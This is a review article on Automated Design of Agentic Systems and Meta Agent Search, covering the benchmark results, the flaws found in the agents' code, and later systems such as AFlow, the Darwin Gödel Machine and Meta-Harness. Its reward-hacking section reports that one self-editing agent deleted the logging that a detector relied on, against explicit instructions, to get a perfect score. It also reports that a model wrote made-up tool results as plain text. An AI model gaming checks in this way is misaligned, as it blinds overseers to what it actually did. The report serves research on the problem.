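# Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS): AI systems that design AI agents

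## The proposal of August 2024 and how Meta Agent Search works

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) is a research area in artificial intelligence that aims to have computers search for good designs of AI agents, which engineers usually design by hand. Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, named the area in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). The paper also introduced Meta Agent Search, an algorithm in which one AI agent writes the code of others. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the code, and the resulting agents ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model also made by OpenAI.

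A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4. An agent is a program that calls a foundation model one or more times, often with tools such as a code interpreter, to solve a task. Hu, Lu and Clune use "agent" and "agentic system" interchangeably. The code, prompts and tools around the model make up the agent's scaffold. ADAS searches over scaffolds and does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

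### The designs to beat

By 2024 researchers had built a number of scaffolds by hand, and the paper uses four of them as baselines throughout. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In this method, the model writes out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. Self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), samples several such chains for one question and keeps the most common answer. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it, repeating until a stopping condition is met. LLM Debate, from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), has several instances of a model answer the same question and then argue over it for a few rounds.

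None of these methods retrains the model, yet the gains can be large. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, Wei and colleagues more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. The same prompting failed on small models, which produced fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and sometimes did worse than with no chain at all. So a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. The need to redo the design work whenever the model or the task changes is probably the best practical reason to automate it.

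### The argument from history

Hu, Lu and Clune lead with a different reason, which is that learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones in machine learning. The argument goes back to Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), and its main example is computer vision. Early researchers tried to program whole vision systems by hand, which worked badly. Later researchers hand-designed only the features, such as HOG and SIFT (recipes for turning edges and textures into numbers), and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features too, and did better.

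Clune saw the same thing happening to the networks themselves. People had designed their layouts by hand for years, until neural architecture search, in which an algorithm tries out layouts, set records on the image benchmarks CIFAR and ImageNet. Clune extrapolated to an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn everything needed for general AI: the architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments. He thought this route somewhat more likely than manual engineering to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. ADAS continues that programme. It treats the scaffold as one more architecture to learn, and counts the meta agent's learning from earlier designs as a form of learning to learn.

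Meta Agent Search looks more like the middle stage of the vision story, where a machine recombined parts that people had made, than like the last stage. Clune said the trend depends on having enough data and computation, and vision networks had plenty of both. Meta Agent Search tries only 30 designs per subject area in most of its experiments. If 30 are enough, it is because GPT-4 has already learned from a great deal of human writing about prompts and agents. In the slides for their conference talk, Hu, Lu and Clune (2025) give the model's prior knowledge of coding and of agents as a reason for the approach.

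### What earlier automation could change

Researchers had already automated parts of agent design. PromptBreeder and OPRO use a foundation model to rewrite the instructions in a prompt and keep the wordings that score well, while the rest of the agent stays fixed. A second group of methods treats an agent as a graph, in which each node is a model call with its own prompt and the edges carry text between calls. GPTSwarm adjusts the connections by reinforcement learning, and DyLAN has a foundation model choose them. These methods can change how an agent's calls are connected, but they cannot give it a new kind of tool.

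According to the paper, an earlier system, Agent Symbolic Learning, had already tried to learn prompts, tools and workflows together. The authors object that such systems either leave out some designs or create spaces that are harder to search. On their conference slides, they therefore claim only that Meta Agent Search is the first ADAS algorithm to allow complete design in code.

They also toned down their claim to the field as a whole. In the abstract of the first version, posted on the preprint server arXiv on 15 August 2024, they "formulate a new research area". By December, in the abstract of a talk at a workshop on "language gamification" at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) instead "describe a newly forming research area". The final version, which appeared in 2025 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, keeps this wording, which is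 fairer given how many predecessors the paper lists. A second workshop at NeurIPS, *Synergizing Reasoning and Decision-Making in Open-World Environments* (2024), picked the paper as one of its three outstanding papers.

### Agent design as a search problem

As TechTalks' *How LLMs can automatically design agentic systems* (2024) points out, ADAS follows neural architecture search in turning design into a search problem. Any ADAS method has three components:

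- The **search space** is the set of agents that the method can represent at all. For OPRO this is a set of prompts, and for GPTSwarm a set of wirings.
- The **search algorithm** is the procedure that picks which agent to try next.
- The **evaluation function** gives each agent a score.

The task is then to find an agent *a* in the space *A* with the highest possible score *f(a)*. The score could include cost, speed or robustness, but Hu, Lu and Clune used only performance on benchmark questions and left the rest for future work. Because *f* does not penalize model calls, an agent that makes twenty calls and scores one point higher ranks above an agent that makes only one call.

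The authors give three reasons for choosing code as the search space. First, programming languages such as Python are Turing complete, meaning that they can express any computation a computer can carry out, so the space includes every possible agent, with whatever prompts, tools and loops it needs. Second, people can read the programs, so they can see what a discovered agent does at each step and reuse parts of it. Third, coding makes up a large share of foundation models' training, so the models are already good at writing the code that defines an agent.

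Turing completeness is the broadest of these arguments and also the least useful, because the existence of a program for an excellent agent does not mean the search will find it. Every general-purpose language is Turing complete, and a space that contains all good agents contains far more useless ones. "Automated Design of Agentic Systems" partly concedes this. It says that programming every component from scratch is inefficient in practice, and suggests supplying ready-made parts such as search-engine tools or functions from LangChain, a popular library for building agents. The search therefore depends mostly on the model's skill at coding. In practice, Meta Agent Search covers the agents that GPT-4 writes in a few dozen attempts, which are a tiny part of the space and rather similar to human designs. Experiments are needed to show whether they include good agents.

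### One turn of the loop

Meta Agent Search gives GPT-4 a framework to build on, so it doesn't have to write a whole application each time. The framework is fewer than 100 lines of Python, not counting comments. It contains a standard record for passing information around (such as a question, an answer or a piece of criticism) and a module that assembles a prompt from these records, queries the model and returns the reply in named fields. An agent's designer can give each module a role, such as "Physics Expert", and a temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

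The meta agent only has to write a single function called "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer. This can take little code, as the paper's example, a version of Self-Refine, shows. One module answers the question and a second one criticises the answer. A loop feeds the criticism back to the first module, at most five times, and stops early if the second module judges the answer correct. The paper adds two tools for the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule that transforms coloured grids. One tool runs a candidate program on the example grids and reports the errors, and the other applies the program to the test grid.

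The search starts from an archive, a growing record of the agents tried so far, with their code and scores. The researchers seed it with the hand-built designs, including chain-of-thought and Self-Refine, so the meta agent begins with working examples of the designs it has to beat. As a check, they also ran the search from an empty archive.

**Design.** The meta agent receives a description of the task area with a sample question, the framework code, the whole archive and a list of common coding mistakes. It returns its reasoning for the new design (the "thought"), a name, and the code of the forward function.

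The same model reviews its proposal in two rounds of reflection before anything runs. In the first round, it compares the design with the archive, looks for bugs and tries to improve the details. If the design is too similar to an old one, the model may propose another. In the second round, it checks the code again against the list of common mistakes.

Meta Agent Search evaluates each new agent on a validation set, which is used only to guide the search. The final measurement uses a separate test set. The validation set has 128 questions each for reading comprehension, maths and general knowledge, but only 32 for science, where the agent answers each question five times. If the agent's code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message, repairs the code and tries again, up to five times.

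**Archiving.** The agent and its score go into the archive, and the next turn begins.

The meta agent receives little feedback on each design. A score on 128 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points when the agent gets half of them right, so it cannot reliably show which of two similar designs is better. The feedback also omits which questions the agent got wrong and why. The authors acknowledge that their evaluation "misses a lot of information" and propose that later versions let the meta agent read the detailed logs of each run.

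### "Interestingly new" agents

In their main prompt, Hu, Lu and Clune ask the model to maximise performance "by proposing interestingly new agents", whereas most optimisers would vary the best design so far. They also tell it to look through the archive for lessons and "stepping stones", to borrow from academic papers in agent research and other fields, and, in capitals, to think outside the box.

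The archive keeps weak agents along with strong ones, and the meta agent sees them all, because an agent with a poor score may still contain a component that is useful in a later design. This idea comes from research on open-ended search, a field in which Clune has long worked. In that field, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman had argued that a search that always pursues the highest score tends to get stuck, because the route to a very good design often passes through designs that look mediocre.

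"Interesting" is hard to define. Older novelty-search methods needed a numerical measure of how far a new candidate lay from earlier ones. Meta Agent Search instead relies on GPT-4's judgement of what is novel, following earlier work by Clune and others that used foundation models in place of human judgements of interestingness. This requires few resources, and it probably screens out trivial variations, such as an old agent with one sentence reworded. But GPT-4 learned to judge novelty from human writing, so the search is likely to favour the kind of novelty that would impress readers of a paper about agents.

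The prompt also leaves the balance between the two goals to the model. GPT-4 decides at each turn whether to explore or to refine what already works, with no stated weights and without the explicit rule that a standard search algorithm has. The authors call their algorithm relatively simple and name better ways of balancing exploration against exploitation as an obvious next step.

People still do a fair amount of the work. Hu and colleagues explain in their code repository that a user who applies the search to a new domain has to rewrite the evaluation function, adjust the prompts and consider adding basic functions for the meta agent to use. People also design the meta agent, whose weights and instructions stay fixed during a run while the archive in its prompt grows. When the run ends, the algorithm returns the whole archive, and Hu and colleagues evaluate the highest-scoring agents on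 the test set.

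## What the experiments found, and how far the numbers carry

Hu, Lu and Clune ran their experiments in 2024, on models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-4o, a version of GPT-4 from May of that year, designed the agents, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo to save money. The search ran for 25 iterations on the ARC puzzles and 30 on each of four other benchmarks. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* puts the cost of one run at about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the others. Most of that paid for GPT-3.5 to answer questions when the new agents were scored, and less went to designing them.

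### Reading, maths, general knowledge and science

DROP tests reading comprehension with questions that need some counting, sorting or arithmetic. MGSM has school maths problems in several languages, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers ran a separate search for each benchmark. They tested the agents on 800 questions per benchmark, except on GPQA, where the agents answered each of 166 questions five times.

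The table compares the discovered agents with the best of seven hand-built ones and with OPRO, which only rewrites prompts. DROP uses an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Best hand-built agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 ± 0.9 (Role Assignment) | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
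| MGSM | 39.0 ± 3.4 (LLM Debate) | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 ± 3.2 (self-consistency) | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| GPQA | 31.6 ± 3.2 (Self-Refine) | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The leads over the hand-built agents, 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM, are far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The DROP intervals look too narrow, because 800 questions leave an uncertainty of about three points either way if most answers are simply right or wrong. The DROP lead is still too large for that uncertainty to explain.

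On MMLU and GPQA the leads are only 3.7 and 3.0 points, and the intervals overlap. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but neither lead is significant at the 5% level if the two scores are treated as independent samples. Under the paper's rule for ties, any score inside the winner's interval is joint best, so Self-Refine is a joint winner on GPQA.

The GPQA interval is also too narrow. Its width matches a test of 830 separate questions, but this test had 166 questions, each attempted five times. A model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again, so repeated attempts add less information than new questions would.

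Hu, Lu and Clune suggest that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many MMLU and GPQA questions, and that no scaffold can supply it. In reading and maths, the model usually has the knowledge it needs, and its errors are more often slips that a second check can catch. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A reviewer of the paper on emptysqua.re makes the same point with an MMLU question about a W-shaped constellation in the northern sky, whose answer is Cassiopeia. If the model lacks that fact and can't search the web, a committee of experts won't help. The reviewer would have preferred agents with internet access and benchmarks that test the scaffold more than the model's memory.

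### ARC, and moving agents to new tasks and models

ARC was so hard for the models of the time that the experiment used only puzzles from the "easy" public training set, with grids of at most five by five cells. Twenty puzzles were used for the search and 60 for the test, and each agent tried every puzzle five times. The best discovered agent got 13.7% right (about 41 of 300 attempts), against 8.0% (24 of 300) for self-consistency, the best of five hand-built agents. The intervals for these two scores overlap as well, and they are also calculated as if repeated attempts at one puzzle were separate puzzles.

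"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" also reports how the discovered agents performed, unchanged, on other benchmarks. They transferred well within maths. The best MGSM agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, where LLM Debate, the best hand-built agent, scored 43.6%. On GSM-Hard, a harder version, it scored 31.2% against 18.0%. The leads were smaller on two easier collections, 4.1 points on SVAMP and 2.6 on ASDiv, but chain-of-thought already scored 78% and 89% there.

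Outside maths, the results were mixed. All three of the top MGSM agents beat the hand-built agents on DROP, scoring between 70.4 and 71.9. On MMLU only one did, with 67.0%, while the other two scored 64.8% and 62.4%, below self-consistency's 65.9%. On GPQA all three scored between 28.6% and 29.9%, below Self-Refine's 31.6%. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* nevertheless states in one caption that the discovered agents "consistently outperform the baselines across all domains". An appendix caption more accurately states that they "can outperform or match" the baselines.

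With GPT-4o in place of GPT-3.5, the three best ARC agents scored 30.0%, 32.3% and 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-built agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's most powerful model, one of the three reached 48.3%, the highest ARC score in the paper. The other two scored 39.7% and 38.7%, about the same as Self-Refine's 39.3%. With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, the agent that had done best on GPT-3.5 scored 5.0%, slightly below Self-Refine's 6.3%.

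A better model helped more than a better scaffold. Plain chain-of-thought scored 6.0% with GPT-3.5 and 25.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is nearly twice the best discovered agent's score with GPT-3.5.

### Inside the best ARC agent

GPT-4o named its best ARC design for GPT-3.5 the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". The agent works in five steps:

1. Five modules each write a program to solve the puzzle. The agent runs the programs on the example grids and drops any that get every example wrong.
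2. A "human-like" critic comments on each surviving program.
3. Three advisers, the Efficiency Expert, the Readability Expert and the Simplicity Expert, comment on it too.
4. A refinement module rewrites each program three times, using the comments.
5. A final module reads the three programs that pass the most examples and writes the answer.

If all five programs survive the first step, this takes 5 + 5 + 15 + 15 + 1 = 41 model calls. Chain-of-thought makes one call, and self-consistency draws five samples. The experiments therefore compare simple methods with an agent that makes far more calls, and the authors did not test what a simple method would score with 41 calls.

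The emptysqua.re reviewer wondered how the experts could help at all, since ARC only checks whether the output grid is correct, and a program's efficiency and readability don't affect the score. The reviewer guessed that the Simplicity Expert might help because a simpler rule may generalise better from a few examples. The reviewer also asked for a test that removes or replaces the experts one by one, but Hu, Lu and Clune don't report one.

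The code in their appendix answers part of the question. It may not be exactly what they ran, because they renamed some variables and the line that sets up the final module would crash as printed. But in the printed code, GPT-3.5's instructions never identify it as an expert. The framework has separate slots for a module's name and its role, and only the role goes into the module's instructions. GPT-4o put "Efficiency Expert" and the other titles in the name slot, so all three advisers get the default role, "helpful assistant", and identical prompts.

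The next lines make this worse by storing each adviser's comment under the adviser's role. All three advisers have the same role, so each comment overwrites the one before and only the last is kept. With five programs, the agent discards the comments from ten of the 41 calls.

The next step is the "structured feedback" in the agent's name. To avoid redundancy, the code joins all the comments together, splits them into words, puts the words in a Python set and joins them up again. A set holds each distinct item once and in no meaningful order, so the comment "the code rotates the grid but should mirror the grid" might reach the refinement module as "mirror but the rotates grid should code". Nobody could tell from that whether the program should rotate the grid or mirror it. The code also scrambles the report on which examples the program failed.

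The refinement step is also flawed because it replaces the old program with a rewritten one whenever the new one passes at least one example, even if the old program passed more.

The elaborate feedback probably contributed little to the result. The remaining steps are fairly ordinary. The agent writes several programs, tests them on the examples, rewrites them a few times and lets the model choose among the best. Those steps could well account for the gain over a single attempt. The authors suggest, based on the transfer results, that GPT-3.5 needs a complex feedback mechanism because it is poor at judging and refining answers, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more refinement. But the complex feedback reached GPT-3.5 as a jumble of words, which undercuts that explanation.

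Other discovered agents are better built. The Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, from the GPQA search, assigns its roles correctly. Specialists in physics, chemistry and biology and a science generalist each answer the question, criticise one another's answers and revise their own, and a final module decides. The whole process takes 21 calls. The emptysqua.re reviewer remarks that these designs closely resemble human institutions such as peer review and editorial boards.

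### Did the search find them, or did luck?

When a search produces dozens of agents, some will score well by chance, so the winner should be picked without using the test set. For the ARC transfer experiments, however, the authors scored every discovered agent on the 60 test puzzles and took the three with the best test accuracy. Among 25 equally good agents, the luckiest could easily score three points above its true level on a test of this size, and the reported lead over self-consistency is 5.7 points. The reruns on other models are a partly independent check. All three agents had clear leads on GPT-4o, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

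*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* does not explain how the winners were chosen for the other four benchmarks, and neither does the README in its code repository. The MGSM figure in the main results, 53.4%, is the highest of the three test scores listed for that benchmark's top agents, which could be a coincidence. Picking the best of 30 on the test set could add around three points by luck. That is small compared with the leads on DROP and MGSM, but about as large as the leads on MMLU and GPQA.

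The paper reports only one search result for each benchmark and setting, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The confidence intervals show how much a finished agent's score might vary, but not how much the result would change if GPT-4o started again and wrote 30 different agents.

The experiment with an empty archive suggests that the search's results could change a lot from run to run. Without the hand-built designs, the search did somewhat worse on DROP (73.9), MMLU (68.5%) and GPQA (32.7%), though it still beat every hand-built agent on all three. On MGSM it scored 67.5%, 14.1 points better than the search that started with those designs. The authors hypothesize that GPT-4o explored more varied strategies without human designs to start from. That may be right, but with one run of each kind, ordinary variation between runs would explain the result equally well. The MGSM difference between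 the two searches is almost as large as the seeded search's lead over LLM Debate. Five more runs of each version would have cost about $3,000 by the authors' own figures.

The experiments also have no control for the growing archive. Hu, Lu and Clune trace the best ARC agent back through the search: varied feedback first appeared in iteration 5, expert evaluators in iteration 11 and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. None of these ideas scored well at first, but the best agent combined them. The researchers take this as evidence that weak designs can be useful stepping stones. The example is awkward, given what the code does with the feedback. To show that the archive helps, they would have needed a comparison with 30 agents that GPT-4o wrote without seeing its earlier attempts. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) later made a comparison of this kind in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for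 Agent Design* and found that showing the meta agent all its previous designs did worse than ignoring them.

### The baselines look weak

All the hand-built agents ran in the authors' own framework, which makes the comparison consistent but doesn't guarantee that the agents ran well. The paper reports 28.0% on MGSM for chain-of-thought on GPT-3.5. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, a third-party listing of published scores, gives 56.3% for the model on the same benchmark, slightly above the seeded search's 53.4%. The listed MMLU score of 69.8% is about the same as the discovered agent's 69.6%, but the listed DROP score of 70.2 is still nine points below the discovered agent's.

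Such comparisons are rough because scores depend heavily on the prompt and the model version. But if the MGSM figure is right, much of the improvement on that benchmark came from fixing a poor baseline, and the DROP result is the paper's most solid.

The GSM8K results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Chain-of-thought scored 34.9% in the ADAS paper. In *Let Me Speak Freely* (2024), a study of how output formats affect language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 49.3% when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The standard deviation was 12 points, so 34.9% is low but not extreme.

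The JSON format may be one cause of the low baselines. The ADAS framework requires every module to reply in a specified JSON format, so the model has to keep the format right while it reasons. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that JSON instructions cut accuracy on reasoning problems by 28 points for GPT-4o mini and 12 points for GPT-4o. Letting the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered 87% of GPT-4o mini's loss. However, those instructions included a schema of 1,774 characters, far longer than the few fields the ADAS framework asks for, and a lighter JSON setting produced a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. Neither study tested the ADAS framework, so the cause of the low baselines is still unknown. Rerunning chain-of-thought with plain-text answers would test the JSON explanation with little compute.

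GPT-4o, the designer, was also much better at these tests than the agents it built. According to OpenAI's *simple evals*, a library of evaluation code and results, it scored 89.9% on MGSM with a simple instruction and no scaffold. It also beat the discovered agents on the other three benchmarks. GPT-4o mini, which the authors describe as less than a third of the price of GPT-3.5, scored 87.0% on MGSM. In August 2024, then, anyone who wanted better answers to school maths problems could have switched to GPT-4o mini instead of running the search. A scaffold could have added at most 13 points to that score.

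## Successors and independent tests, late 2024 to 2026

About two months after the ADAS paper appeared, another group replaced its search procedure and reported that the original did worse than using no scaffold. Several more replacements followed. Other researchers tested the premise by examining whether a meta agent learns from its earlier designs and whether coding agents can build agents as well as people do.

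### AFlow: a tree in place of a list

Meta Agent Search puts its archive of past agents into the prompt as one long list. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AFlow* that information gets lost as this list grows, so AFlow keeps its agents in a tree instead. Each node is a complete program, and each branch is a single change to a program.

The search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each round has four steps:

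1. The algorithm picks an agent at random from the top scorers and the blank starting template. Higher scores improve an agent's chances, but the algorithm spreads a fifth of the probability evenly, so it can always start afresh.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changes a prompt or some code. It sees which changes to this agent have helped or failed before, along with logs of the agent's answers and the correct ones.
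3. The new agent answers the validation questions five times.
4. The algorithm records on the parent whether the change helped.

This gives the designer much better feedback than the bare score in Meta Agent Search. AFlow also includes ready-made parts, such as voting among several answers, but in the one reported test, on GSM8K maths problems, they raised its score only from 93.1% to 93.5%. Plain GPT-4o mini already scored 92.7%, so there was little room for any method to improve on it.

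AFlow averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks, with GPT-4o mini answering the questions for every method. Self-consistency, the best hand-built method, averaged 76.0, GPT-4o mini alone averaged 72.8, and ADAS averaged 67.2. ADAS did worst on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 35.4% against 48.6% for the model alone, and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where it scored 53.4% against 71.8%.

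The ADAS figures are questionable. AFlow's team ran the baseline, on several benchmarks that Hu, Lu and Clune had never used. The original ADAS archive starts with chain-of-thought, which scored 48.8% on MATH in the same comparison, so a search that could return its best archived agent should not have scored 13 points lower. Perhaps the team counted only newly designed agents, or the ADAS code did not transfer well to the new tasks. AFlow's lead of about four points over self-consistency is better evidence that its search works.

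### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent stays the same, however good the agents it designs become. Hu, Lu and Clune removed that limit in their next system, built with Jenny Zhang and Robert Lange. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that solves programming tasks and also rewrites its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a real AI agent, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead.

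The starting agent is a small Python program that calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The search runs for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

The search first picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, written as a request that a software engineer might receive. The parent then carries out the request on its own code to produce a child. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, the child first attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents attempt 200 in total. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

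Any agent in the archive can become a parent again unless its score is already perfect, so the archive grows into a branching tree. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

The first factor is larger for agents with higher scores, and the second is larger for agents with fewer children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves a fifth and has no children gets 0.05, so a weak agent still has a real chance of being chosen.

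The self-improvement is narrower than the name suggests. The agent can't change the selection rule or the archive, and o1 comes up with the idea for each change, using a prompt the researchers wrote. Only the agent's skill at implementing these ideas can improve from one generation to the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks will also implement the ideas better, which is reasonable since both are coding tasks.

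The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks used in the search and has not been checked on a larger set, so it may be somewhat inflated too.

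Some of the improvements fixed limitations that the researchers had deliberately left in the simple starting agent. Its editing tool could only replace whole files, while later versions could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. They could also attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best solution. Still, the final agent roughly matched the best open-source SWE-bench agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, and it far outscored Aider, a popular hand-built agent, on Polyglot.

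The SWE-bench agent also did well with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, transferred poorly. It scored only 1.3 points higher than the starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues also count these results as evidence of generality.

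### What the self-editing adds

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered. One of these versions copied ADAS by having the unchanged starting agent make every modification.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| ADAS-style: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
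| Greedy: always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The ADAS-style version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, and self-editing added the rest. Without the archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad modification harmed every later version built on it.

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point advantage over the ADAS-style version is probably real, but the researchers don't report repeated runs of the reduced versions. A full SWE-bench run also cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, whereas the ADAS-style and no-archive versions cost about $10,000 each. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the ADAS-style search would have found with the same budget.

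### Reward hacking in a side experiment

When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as plain text, without running the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the system to try to fix this problem. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent received the maximum score of 2.0 if it really used tools throughout and never imitated a call.

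In 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its changes included better logging and attempts to strip invented results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but one of them had removed the code that logged the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector could no longer catch any results the model invented. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of hacking was more common when the code was visible.

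### Later self-editing agents

Later systems altered other parts of the loop. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents made the modification procedure itself editable.

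### Meta-Harness: letting the meta agent read the logs

Hu, Lu and Clune had suggested that later meta agents should read the detailed logs of each run. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale ("harness" is their word for a scaffold). Its meta agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It has a folder with the code, scores and full execution records of every earlier candidate, including the prompts, tool calls and model outputs. It searches this folder with ordinary command-line tools, so the history doesn't have to fit into a prompt. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per iteration.

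The logs made a large difference on text classification. The median scaffold scored 34.6% when the meta agent received only code and scores, which is about what the 2024 meta agent received. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median to 34.9%, and providing the full records raised it to 50.0%. These scores are on the questions used in the search. On separate test questions, the selected scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-built one, and put less than a quarter as much text into the model's context.

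The result on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks in a computer terminal, is much weaker. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the working model, the discovered scaffold solved 37.6% of tasks, against 35.5% for the best hand-built rival, a lead of about two tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the scaffold and to score it. They defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for task-specific tricks. But a search that tries many candidates could easily gain two tasks by luck.

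Lee and colleagues leave nearly all decisions about the search to the meta agent, but two later papers suggest that outside direction still helps. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (*AutoDesign*, 2026) optimised a scaffold for making academic posters. In the run they show, the score levelled off until a person redirected the search. Ai, Liu and colleagues (*Where Autonomy Belongs*, 2026) studied the evolution of programs more generally. They report that a coding agent wrote good candidates, but that letting it also direct the search lowered scores and raised costs. They have an interest in this result because their own system separates the two jobs.

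### Does the meta agent learn from its archive?

El and colleagues, at Stanford, added the control that the 2024 experiments lacked. They ran an ADAS-style search on DROP, MGSM, MMLU and GPQA, three times for each condition, and varied only which agents they showed the meta agent before it wrote the next one. In the first condition, they showed it every earlier design, as in Meta Agent Search. In the second, they showed it only the seven hand-built starting agents, so it could not build on its own designs. In the third, which they called "evolutionary", they showed it the seven best agents so far.

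The table gives scores on held-out test questions for the agent that did best during the search.

| Benchmark | Best hand-built agent | Sees all designs | Sees only hand-built designs | Sees the seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

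The original method still beat the hand-built agents on average. This partly replicates the ADAS result and is another reason to doubt AFlow's figures for the method. But the meta agent did better when it ignored its earlier designs. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, the benchmark on which Hu, Lu and Clune's own search had done better when it started from an empty archive. On the other three benchmarks, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

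El and colleagues conclude that evolutionary selection works best. On the questions used during the search, the 15 best agents from each search averaged 53.1 with evolutionary selection, 51.2 with only the hand-built designs and 44.0 with the full archive. On the test questions, however, evolutionary selection scored slightly lower than using only the hand-built designs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, made almost no progress without its archive. It picks one old agent from the archive and modifies its code, while Meta Agent Search puts every old agent into a single prompt. The two results are compatible, because keeping old designs can be useful even if showing them all at once is a mistake.

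### Similar agents and a high price

A search produces dozens of agents, and sending each question to the most suitable one helps only if the agents have different strengths. El and colleagues compared which questions each agent got right and found a lot of overlap, especially with evolutionary selection. Agents designed without access to earlier ones were somewhat more varied, and together they answered the most questions correctly.

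The researchers also calculated when a designed agent pays for itself. Suppose the search costs *D*, and the resulting agent costs *c* per question and answers a share *p* correctly. After *n* questions, the average cost per correct answer is (*D* + *nc*) / (*np*), which falls towards *c*/*p* as *n* grows but stays above it. If a hand-built agent's cost per correct answer is less than *c*/*p*, the designed agent will never become cheaper.

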